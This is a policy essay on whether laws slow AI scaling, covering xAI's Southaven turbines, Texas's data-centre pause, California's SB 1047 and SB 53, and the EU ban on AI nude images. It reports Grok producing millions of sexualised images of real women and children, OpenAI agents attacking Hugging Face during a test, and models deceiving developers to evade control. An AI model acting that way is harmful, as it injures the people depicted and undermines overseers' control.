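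xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its turbines were mobile sources of pollution, that the NAACP lacked standing, and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional. The Justice Department claimed that it could end the suit by itself. Its motion described the case as an attempt to cut off power to AI that supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026).

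Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's motion on 19 October 2026 and xAI's on 30 October. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reported that she held the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reported that she also declined to treat national security as relevant.

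These rulings let the case continue but did not stop the turbines. The NAACP had asked for a preliminary injunction in May, and Brown had not ruled on it by the end of October. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal, as Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*. Mississippi's regulator, which is not a party to the case, said Brown's order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

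### Whether the turbines went away

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines from Southaven. It made that agreement with the state regulator in July, three months after the NAACP sued. The removals would start in August 2026 and finish in July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). By then the company expects to have a permanent plant of 1.2 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity that the NAACP first sued over.

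| | Memphis | Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| Most turbines without a permit | 35 | 69 |
| Turbines removed | 20 | All 69 due to go by July 2027 |
| Turbines with a permit | 15 | 41 permanent ones |
| Pollution controls | Required by September 2025 | On some temporary turbines; the NAACP disputes the new plant's permit |
| Court order to stop | None | None by the end of October 2026 |

At both sites, the company removed some turbines and regulators legalised others. Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Mississippi Today, 2026) reports that the regulator had also let some of the temporary turbines run for five months beyond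 their 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late.

The lawsuit may leave Southaven with cleaner air, which matters to residents with asthma, but it does much less for anyone who hoped to limit AI scaling. While the case continued, Musk said that Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million Nvidia Blackwell chips by the end of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026). In May, Musk's company agreed to give Anthropic access to 300 megawatts of computing capacity at the first Memphis site (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*, 2026). Another frontier developer can therefore use the capacity that Memphis residents fought over, even if xAI doesn't need it.

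Fines are unlikely to change this. The Clean Air Act allows a penalty of $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $45 million for a full year. That is less than a quarter of one percent of the $20 billion xAI has said it will invest in Southaven. A court could count several violations a day, making the total much larger, but xAI would still have had the electricity when it wanted it.

Earlier enforcement could have significantly delayed xAI. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that xAI received its permit for the permanent plant in March 2026, seven months after the first temporary turbines arrived. If the regulator had read the rules in July 2025 as Brown later did, xAI would have had to wait for a permit or find its electricity elsewhere. This is good evidence for Ellen's claim that enforcing existing law can slow scaling, but the law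 had to be enforced from the start. The lawsuit was filed after the turbines were running, too late to cause that delay.

### The pause in Texas

Texas tried to act before the data centres were running. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which operates the main power grid, to stop approving new connections for data centres until they had audited them. Developers would have to disclose their financing, ownership, power and water use, and how they were addressing noise and other effects on neighbours. Only 28 of 377 data-centre firms had replied to an earlier commission survey about their water and power use, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*.

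The order seemed very broad in scope at first. According to KETR's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026), ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects requesting 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. KETR also reports that about 90 percent of the new requests came from data centres. ERCOT also postponed Batch Zero, a study of how much power it could allocate to a first group of large customers.

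Queue figures like these exceed what developers will build, because developers often apply in several places before choosing one. The order also exempted data centres outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and those that generate their own power and don't need the grid. Two weeks after Abbott's order, the number of projects facing an audit had fallen to at most 300, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*. On 27 August about 300 large data centres still faced possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

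In his letter, Abbott praised the state's "national leadership in technological innovation and investment" (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026), and he never presented the pause as a way to restrain AI. A trade group for data-centre companies hoped the audit would separate responsible developers from the rest. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle".

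The exemption for on-site power could leave some neighbours worse off. A developer that can't wait for the grid may install gas turbines, as xAI did. This could avoid raising everyone's electricity bills but pollute the air around one town. The developer would also get its computing power sooner than a rival that waited for the audit.

### What local opposition has stopped

Residents have had clearer victories against individual projects. Heatmap Pro, which sells energy developers data on local opposition, counted at least 25 data-centre projects in the United States that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts in total. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.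 But $46 billion of that was only delayed, so Heatmap's count is the better guide to how much opponents have stopped.

Even Heatmap's figure doesn't measure how much computing power the country lost to local opposition. A developer may give up a site for financial reasons after residents object to it, or build the same data centre in the next county. But the count also misses projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

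xAI's permanent plant at Southaven will supply 1.2 gigawatts, about a quarter of the total for the cancelled projects on Heatmap's list. OpenAI said in September 2025 that its Stargate project had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, more than that whole total. Some of Stargate's capacity may not be built, but other developers are planning data centres too.

Opposition has spread since then, and some councils and counties have imposed moratoria, which developers can challenge in court. In November 2026 a Missouri judge refused to suspend Springfield's moratorium because a developer had not shown that it was causing irreparable harm. A month earlier, plaintiffs had won an injunction against a similar moratorium in Missouri's Benton County, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026).

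### The comparison with coal

Ellen modelled his strategy on the Sierra Club's campaign against coal. In the early 2000s, American utilities planned a wave of new coal plants. The club fought them one at a time on whatever violation it could find, so it could win a case without persuading a judge about climate change. It challenged air and water permits, and argued before state utility commissions that customers would pay too much.

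The same reasoning explains why campaigners with different aims might cooperate. Suppose a power company wants to build a coal plant without proper planning permission, and the neighbours sue because it would spoil their view. An environmental group should probably support them, even though moving the plant ten miles away would satisfy the neighbours without helping the climate. The lawsuit would delay the company and cost it money, and because good sites are hard to find, the company may abandon the plant. People worried about extinction from AI can support residents worried about data centre noise for the same reason.

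The Sierra Club says its coal campaign helped to stop more than 170 proposed plants. In 2011, Michael Bloomberg's foundation gave it $50 million to push for existing plants to close. By 2023, more than 350 of the roughly 530 plants operating in 2010 had closed or had a closing date. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2005 to about 16 percent in 2023.

Most of the fall in American coal consumption had causes other than lawsuits. *Can Coal Make a Comeback?* (2017), by Trevor Houser, Jason Bordoff and Peter Marsters of Columbia University, attributed 49 percent of the fall to cheap natural gas, 26 percent to lower demand than forecasters had expected, and 18 percent to renewable energy. This leaves 7 percent for all other causes, including lawsuits, though the categories overlap, since campaigners also lobbied for wind and solar power.

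The campaign probably had more effect on the plants that utilities never built, because it delayed them until gas prices collapsed. A utility that finished a coal plant in 2007 would have had good reason to run it for decades, but one that was still fighting over permits when gas prices fell could cancel the plant and build something cheaper.

That is encouraging for Ellen, whose case also depends on buying time. But AI differs from coal in three ways that make the strategy weaker:

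- **The cause of the harm.** Burning coal produces both the soot that hurts neighbours and the carbon that warms the planet, so closing a plant stops both. The turbines at Southaven pollute the air, but any danger from xAI's models comes from the models. A model trained on nuclear or geothermal power is no less dangerous than one trained on gas.
- **The cost of compliance.** Filters for an old coal plant could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owner might close the plant instead. An AI company can fit controls to its turbines for a small fraction of what it spends on chips.
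- **The replacement.** When a coal plant closed, a gas plant with about half the carbon emissions often took its place. If residents block a data centre, the replacement is likely to be another data centre.

### How much time a lost data centre buys

Blocking data centres could still reduce the risk of catastrophe if it slowed the training of frontier models. The delay depends on how quickly developers would otherwise have added computing power. If a developer's computing power would have grown by a factor *g* every year, losing a fraction *f* of that power puts the developer log(1/(1 − *f*)) / log(*g*) years behind schedule.

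Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The table uses 4.5-fold annual growth and, for comparison, annual doubling.

| Share of computing power lost | Delay if it grows 4.5-fold a year | Delay if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 25 percent | 10 weeks | 22 weeks |
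| 50 percent | 24 weeks | 52 weeks |

These figures are rough, and in some respects they make the strategy look more effective than it is. They assume that the developer would have used the lost capacity for training and can't replace it. But a company that is short of chips can prioritise training over serving customers, train across several sites, or rent capacity from another company, as Anthropic did from xAI. It can also find ways to train the same model with less computing power. A delay of a few weeks is very short compared with the decades that Ellen thought safety researchers would need.

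Going by the table, local opposition would matter more if developers' computing power grew more slowly, because each lost data centre would then delay them longer. It would also matter more if opponents blocked one of the few sites large enough for frontier training, though the Justice Department's intervention at Southaven suggests that the government would resist hardest at such sites.

Whether blocking one data centre reduces the total number built depends on what developers are short of. Some large gas turbines now have waiting lists of more than five years. If developers are short of turbines, blocking one site mainly frees its turbines for another, especially if they are already mounted on trailers. But if developers are short of places where they can legally connect a large data centre to power, blocking a site does reduce the total. A statewide limit on connections would therefore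 reduce it more than a dozen local victories would, provided the limit also covered companies that generate their own electricity, which Texas exempted.

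## Bans on AI-made sexual images

Regulators abroad reacted within days when xAI's chatbot, Grok, began posting pictures of undressed women on X, the social network that xAI owned. By contrast, Mississippi's regulator let xAI run gas turbines in Southaven for a year without an air permit. Private plaintiffs have also sued xAI over Grok's pictures, but government bodies acted first.

Grok has a public account on X, where it answers questions and edits pictures on request. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Many users asked the chatbot to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results publicly. In the New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions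 of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### How many images

The reporters used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of the images and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

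The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk has sued over earlier work, estimated a higher figure of about three million sexualised images. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and scaled up the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

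Both samples are far too large for chance to explain the gap. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The newspaper's figure is the safer estimate for women, while the Center's is a better guide to the total. Neither figure is a count of victims, since some users, like Musk, were making pictures of themselves. The Center did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

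The figure for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The age of someone in a generated picture is also hard to judge.

### Ofcom's letter and X's response

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting users. On 8 January X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block a site in Britain (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 14 January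 X added technical barriers to stop Grok from undressing people in images, and announced that it no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothes.

At the same time, the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and French ministers complained to prosecutors.

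X restricted the feature twice within ten days of Ofcom's letter, although no court had ordered it to. Publicity surely contributed. But Musk had answered early complaints from public figures with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* (2026), so the regulators probably deserve some of the credit.

The changes were limited. Grok mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Restricting Grok also did not affect other tools. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on the network extends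 far beyond one chatbot.

X already had duties that should have prevented much of this. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports under that law had assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In early December 2026 she described the Commission's investigation of X as unresolved, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its own investigation in October.

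### Removing a picture or preventing it

In the United States, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic one made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

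The Act depends on publication. A victim usually has to find the picture before she can ask a platform to remove it, and by then strangers may have saved it. If a man makes an intimate picture of a colleague and keeps it on his phone, he has not published anything, and the Act puts no duty on the company whose software made it. Grok was unusual because its own account posted the pictures. A prosecutor would have to decide whether the user who asked for a picture or the company that ran the account had "knowingly" published it.

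European lawmakers wanted to act before the harm is done. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that removing content afterwards is far from enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The conditions of the ban differ for providers and users.

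| | Take It Down Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | People who publish images; platforms that receive a request | Companies that supply AI systems; some people who use them |
| When the duty begins | On publication, or on a victim's request | Before a company releases the system |
| Images that stay private | Outside the Act | Within the ban |
| Safeguards in the AI system | No requirement | Adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse |
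| Maximum penalty | Prison for publishers; civil penalties for platforms | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU ban applies to systems, not models. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product a company builds around it, with an interface, filters and rules of use. The regulation's preamble states that providers may continue developing the technical ability to make such images. A company can therefore train a model that can make them, but it can't supply a system in the EU whose purpose is to do so. It also can't supply a general image generator without reasonable and adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical work.

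The ban covers users, whom the AI Act calls deployers, only when they set out to make the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law, rather than the ban, therefore apparently applies to a teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a classmate, and the main burden of the ban falls on providers.

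This approach acts closer to the source of the images than the American design, because the company that built the system must prevent them from being made. How close depends on which safeguards the company picks. The preamble lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which change the model. It also lists filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and detection of abuse, which a company can add without changing the model. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, but the regulation does not require any particular one.

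Most companies will probably prefer filters. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that it had trained on data with most of the nudity filtered out. Users complained that it drew human bodies badly, and two weeks later the company loosened the filter for its next version.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it", as quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), but the text leaves the technology legal and regulates the product. It would also have missed much of what Grok produced, because the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, apparently including most of the bikini edits. The ban would probably not cover a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, which UA.News' *EU ban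 on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites as part of the scandal that led to the ban.

Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. But the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, and it published draft guidelines that are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

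The missing national regulators matter less for Grok, because the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that are part of a very large platform. But the AI Office begins its assessment of such a system with the platform's own risk report under the Digital Services Act, and X had left Grok out of its reports. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only needed to enforce the ones it had. The new ban does add a duty on the maker of the system, whether or not it runs a social network, but it does not fix a company ignoring its duties or a regulator taking a year to respond.

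### Why the ban came first

The amendment that introduced this ban also postponed much of the AI Act. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or identify people from their faces. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

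The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, before the scandal, to simplify the AI Act for businesses and make Europe more competitive. Members of the European Parliament added the ban to their negotiating position in March. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban took effect eleven months after Grok began generating images that undressed people.

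The amendment's preamble describes non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence, mainly against women, and argues that undressing apps allow abuse on a scale that urgently requires an explicit ban. It gives practical reasons for the postponement: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, several countries had not set up the authorities to check compliance, and keeping the original date would have raised costs. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, objected that the amendment postpones safeguards and creates loopholes that mainly benefit technology companies, ComplexDiscovery reported.

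The EU's timetable supports Ellen less strongly than it first appears to. A harm with visible victims got its own ban in under a year, while a set of duties about risk was delayed by 16 months, but the harms those duties address are often just as concrete. Someone who loses a job because of biased hiring software has suffered a present harm, and Bender and Hanna's list of real harms included discrimination and wrongful arrests. The amendment also kept the dates for the Act's duties on general-purpose models, including models that could pose systemic risks, even though many of those risks are still hypothetical. If concreteness had decided the timetable, the EU would probably have delayed the duties on general-purpose models and kept the others on schedule.

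The ban's narrowness explains more. A company can understand an order not to supply a particular kind of product without waiting for a technical standard, whereas "high-risk" rules on data quality or human oversight need a lot of detail before anyone can check compliance. Hardly any respectable company wanted to defend undressing apps, while industry lobbied hard to delay the broader duties. Lawmakers could also add the ban to a bill they were already rushing to finish before 2 August. Politicians were among the victims too, and Entrevue reported that a German study listed 50 members of the European Parliament who appeared in deepfake pornography.

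The concreteness of the harm surely helped, because it is easier to legislate about an AI-made nude image of a real woman than about a missing standard. One amendment can't show how much this mattered compared with other factors. Similarly, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 when Congress had passed no general AI safety law, but the bill was also narrow and had few opponents.

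### Safeguards against other misuse

To comply with the EU ban, a developer has to consider before release how people will misuse its system, test whether they can, add safeguards, watch for people who get around them, and fix what fails. Stopping someone who wants help making a pathogen takes much the same work and many of the same tools, including refusal training, classifiers that check prompts and answers, and systems that detect suspicious accounts. A safety team of two or three people could hardly do this properly for nude pictures, let alone pathogens. If the ban forces a company with so small a team to hire more people and test features before launch, it addresses a cause of both problems. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, expects the ban to "at least force large companies to think more about protective measures".

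Filtering the training data may be the most useful method to carry over. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that small language models resisted long attempts to teach them about biological threats if developers had removed such material from the original training data. The models could still use the information when someone pasted it into a prompt, so this method needs others alongside it.

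But safeguards against nude images don't stop a model from giving dangerous help with pathogens. Software can recognise a naked body fairly easily, while a dangerous answer about biology may look like a page from a textbook, and a careful user can spread the questions over several conversations. Catching such answers requires different experts, tests and classifiers, and the EU ban gives developers no reason to pay for them.

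The two problems also differ in how much failure people can tolerate. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of a forbidden image. If a filter had stopped 99 percent of the roughly three million sexualised images in January, about 30,000 would have got through, which would still have been terrible for the people in them but a huge improvement overall. A filter that stopped 99 percent of attempts to get help with a pandemic weapon might still let through the one that led to a pandemic.

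These safeguards are also designed for dangers that come from users' requests. They would do little about a system that acts dangerously on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were in a test, and the ban covers providers only when they put a system on the market or into service, so a developer can comply fully while training a larger model and testing it privately.

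The ban offers almost nothing to someone who, like Ellen, wants to slow scaling, because image filters cost little compared with the chips and electricity for a frontier model, and the preamble expressly protects the development of new capabilities. The ban's value for preventing catastrophe depends on whether it makes companies test for dangers beyond the one it names. Legislators could extend the approach by banning systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce some other dangerous output, but they would have to describe that output first.

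## Laws written to prevent catastrophes

California's legislators have twice tried to write a legal definition of an AI disaster that had not happened. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Ellen thought that rules about vaguely defined future risks would leave companies free to keep scaling. SB 1047 looks at first like the kind of bill he meant, because an analysis by the California State Assembly described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

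### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists the "critical harms" it was meant to prevent. One is mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Others are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill gives no number for mass casualties and covers other grave harms "of comparable severity", so a developer could not tell from the text exactly what it had to prevent.

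According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI laws, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition has no clause for comparable harms, and it doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

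Fifty-one deaths is closer to a factory explosion than to human extinction. The legislators could therefore regulate without settling how likely extinction is.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million, for some harms | More than $1 billion of property damage |
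| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Company revenue | No threshold | Most duties apply above $500 million a year |
| Before training | Written safety plan, cybersecurity, ability to shut the model down | No separate requirement |
| Before release | Risk assessment and safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published report on the model, with a summary of risk assessments |
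| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | None required; the company describes any it uses |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and an injunction. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, regardless of the developer's size. At its May 2026 revenue run rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to a September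 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly.

The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A laboratory funded by investors, with nothing on sale, could train a very large model and avoid most of SB 53's requirements. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only developers with revenue above $500 million.

### The argument over SB 1047

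SB 1047 passed the Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 15 (CalMatters, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Supporters said the bill required little that was new. A campaign site's explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, pointed out that its duties applied to very few developers and that the leading ones had already promised the White House that they would run similar tests. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the bill required only reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. But a negligence case normally starts with an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction for a breach that had not yet hurt anyone.

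A judge might struggle to apply that standard. An engineer can calculate how much pressure a latch should hold, but there is no agreed method for deciding whether a language model poses an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties. The bill directed courts to consider how good the company's safety plan was and how faithfully the company followed it. It also directed them to compare the plan with those of developers with similar models, which would be of little use if the whole industry were careless.

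The bill also posed a problem for companies that let anyone download their models' parameters. They would have had to take reasonable care that copies modified by others did not cause critical harm, even though they could not recall those copies. Meta was then releasing its best models this way. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and start-up founder, argued that the bill would harm American innovation, Fortune (2024) reported.

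Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's threshold, which singled out models by their size and cost. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules to depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

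Newsom's point about small models supports a wider bill, and Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had really vetoed this one for covering too little. The point about basic functions is also weak. One customer may use a model to summarise emails while another uses the same model to plan a cyberattack, and a regulator can learn nothing about the second use from the first.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues against regulating models by size. General-purpose models have so many uses, it argues, that a rule for the model itself must leave out the details that make any particular use harmful. Such a rule has to rely on technical facts such as training compute, which are easy to measure but are a poor guide to harm. The paper proposes regulating uses and effects instead. This argument is persuasive for hiring software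 or legal advice, but much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control during a test, when nobody has put it to any use. Compute is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training the model, which is when some precautions have to begin.

Compute thresholds go out of date. *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*, published on Mondaq, cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold meant for the most advanced models would then cover many ordinary ones, while more efficient training might let a dangerous model stay below it. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

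Newsom wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he never claimed that future risks were too vague to regulate. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, so Ellen was right that known harms make easier targets. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, including Li, which recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener turned these recommendations into SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called a "weaker sequel".

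### Breaches that a court can see

Under SB 53, judges don't have to decide how dangerous a model is. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside testers, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company violates the law if it doesn't follow the framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

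Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model for its ability to help with pathogens, and the company skips the test to release a model before a rival does. California's attorney general needs to show only what the framework promised, when the model was released, and that the test was not done. He does not have to prove that the model could help anyone make a virus, or estimate the chance that someone would try. He also does not need an injured resident, because the state would be enforcing its own statute in its own courts. Hunt, by contrast, had to show a federal court a personal injury.

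A legislature can therefore regulate an uncertain risk without resolving the uncertainty, and Ellen's claim about vagueness is too broad. But his suspicion that companies would keep a lot of discretion is well founded. SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects but sets no level of safety for any of them. A company that never promises to run the biologists' test doesn't breach its framework by skipping it. It can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 also doesn't limit the size of the models a company may train.

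The rules on incidents have similar gaps. A near miss, an incident that could easily have done far more damage, is often the best warning a regulator will get. If thieves copied a model's parameters but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require a report. SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed several of SB 53's incident categories to cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

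In one important exception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This requirement applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Such reports are valuable to anyone worried about losing control of AI, but the public will learn little from them because the state keeps them confidential and publishes only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which are confidential too.

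### Enforcement up to December 2026

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported in November, before SB 53 took effect, that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would have to find violations without routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

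The first public accusation came from an outside watchdog group, The Midas Project. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

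A judge could settle that dispute by reading OpenAI's framework and deciding what it required, without any theory of machine intelligence. However, OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous sentence and benefited from the ambiguity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the accusation especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He summarized the law's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

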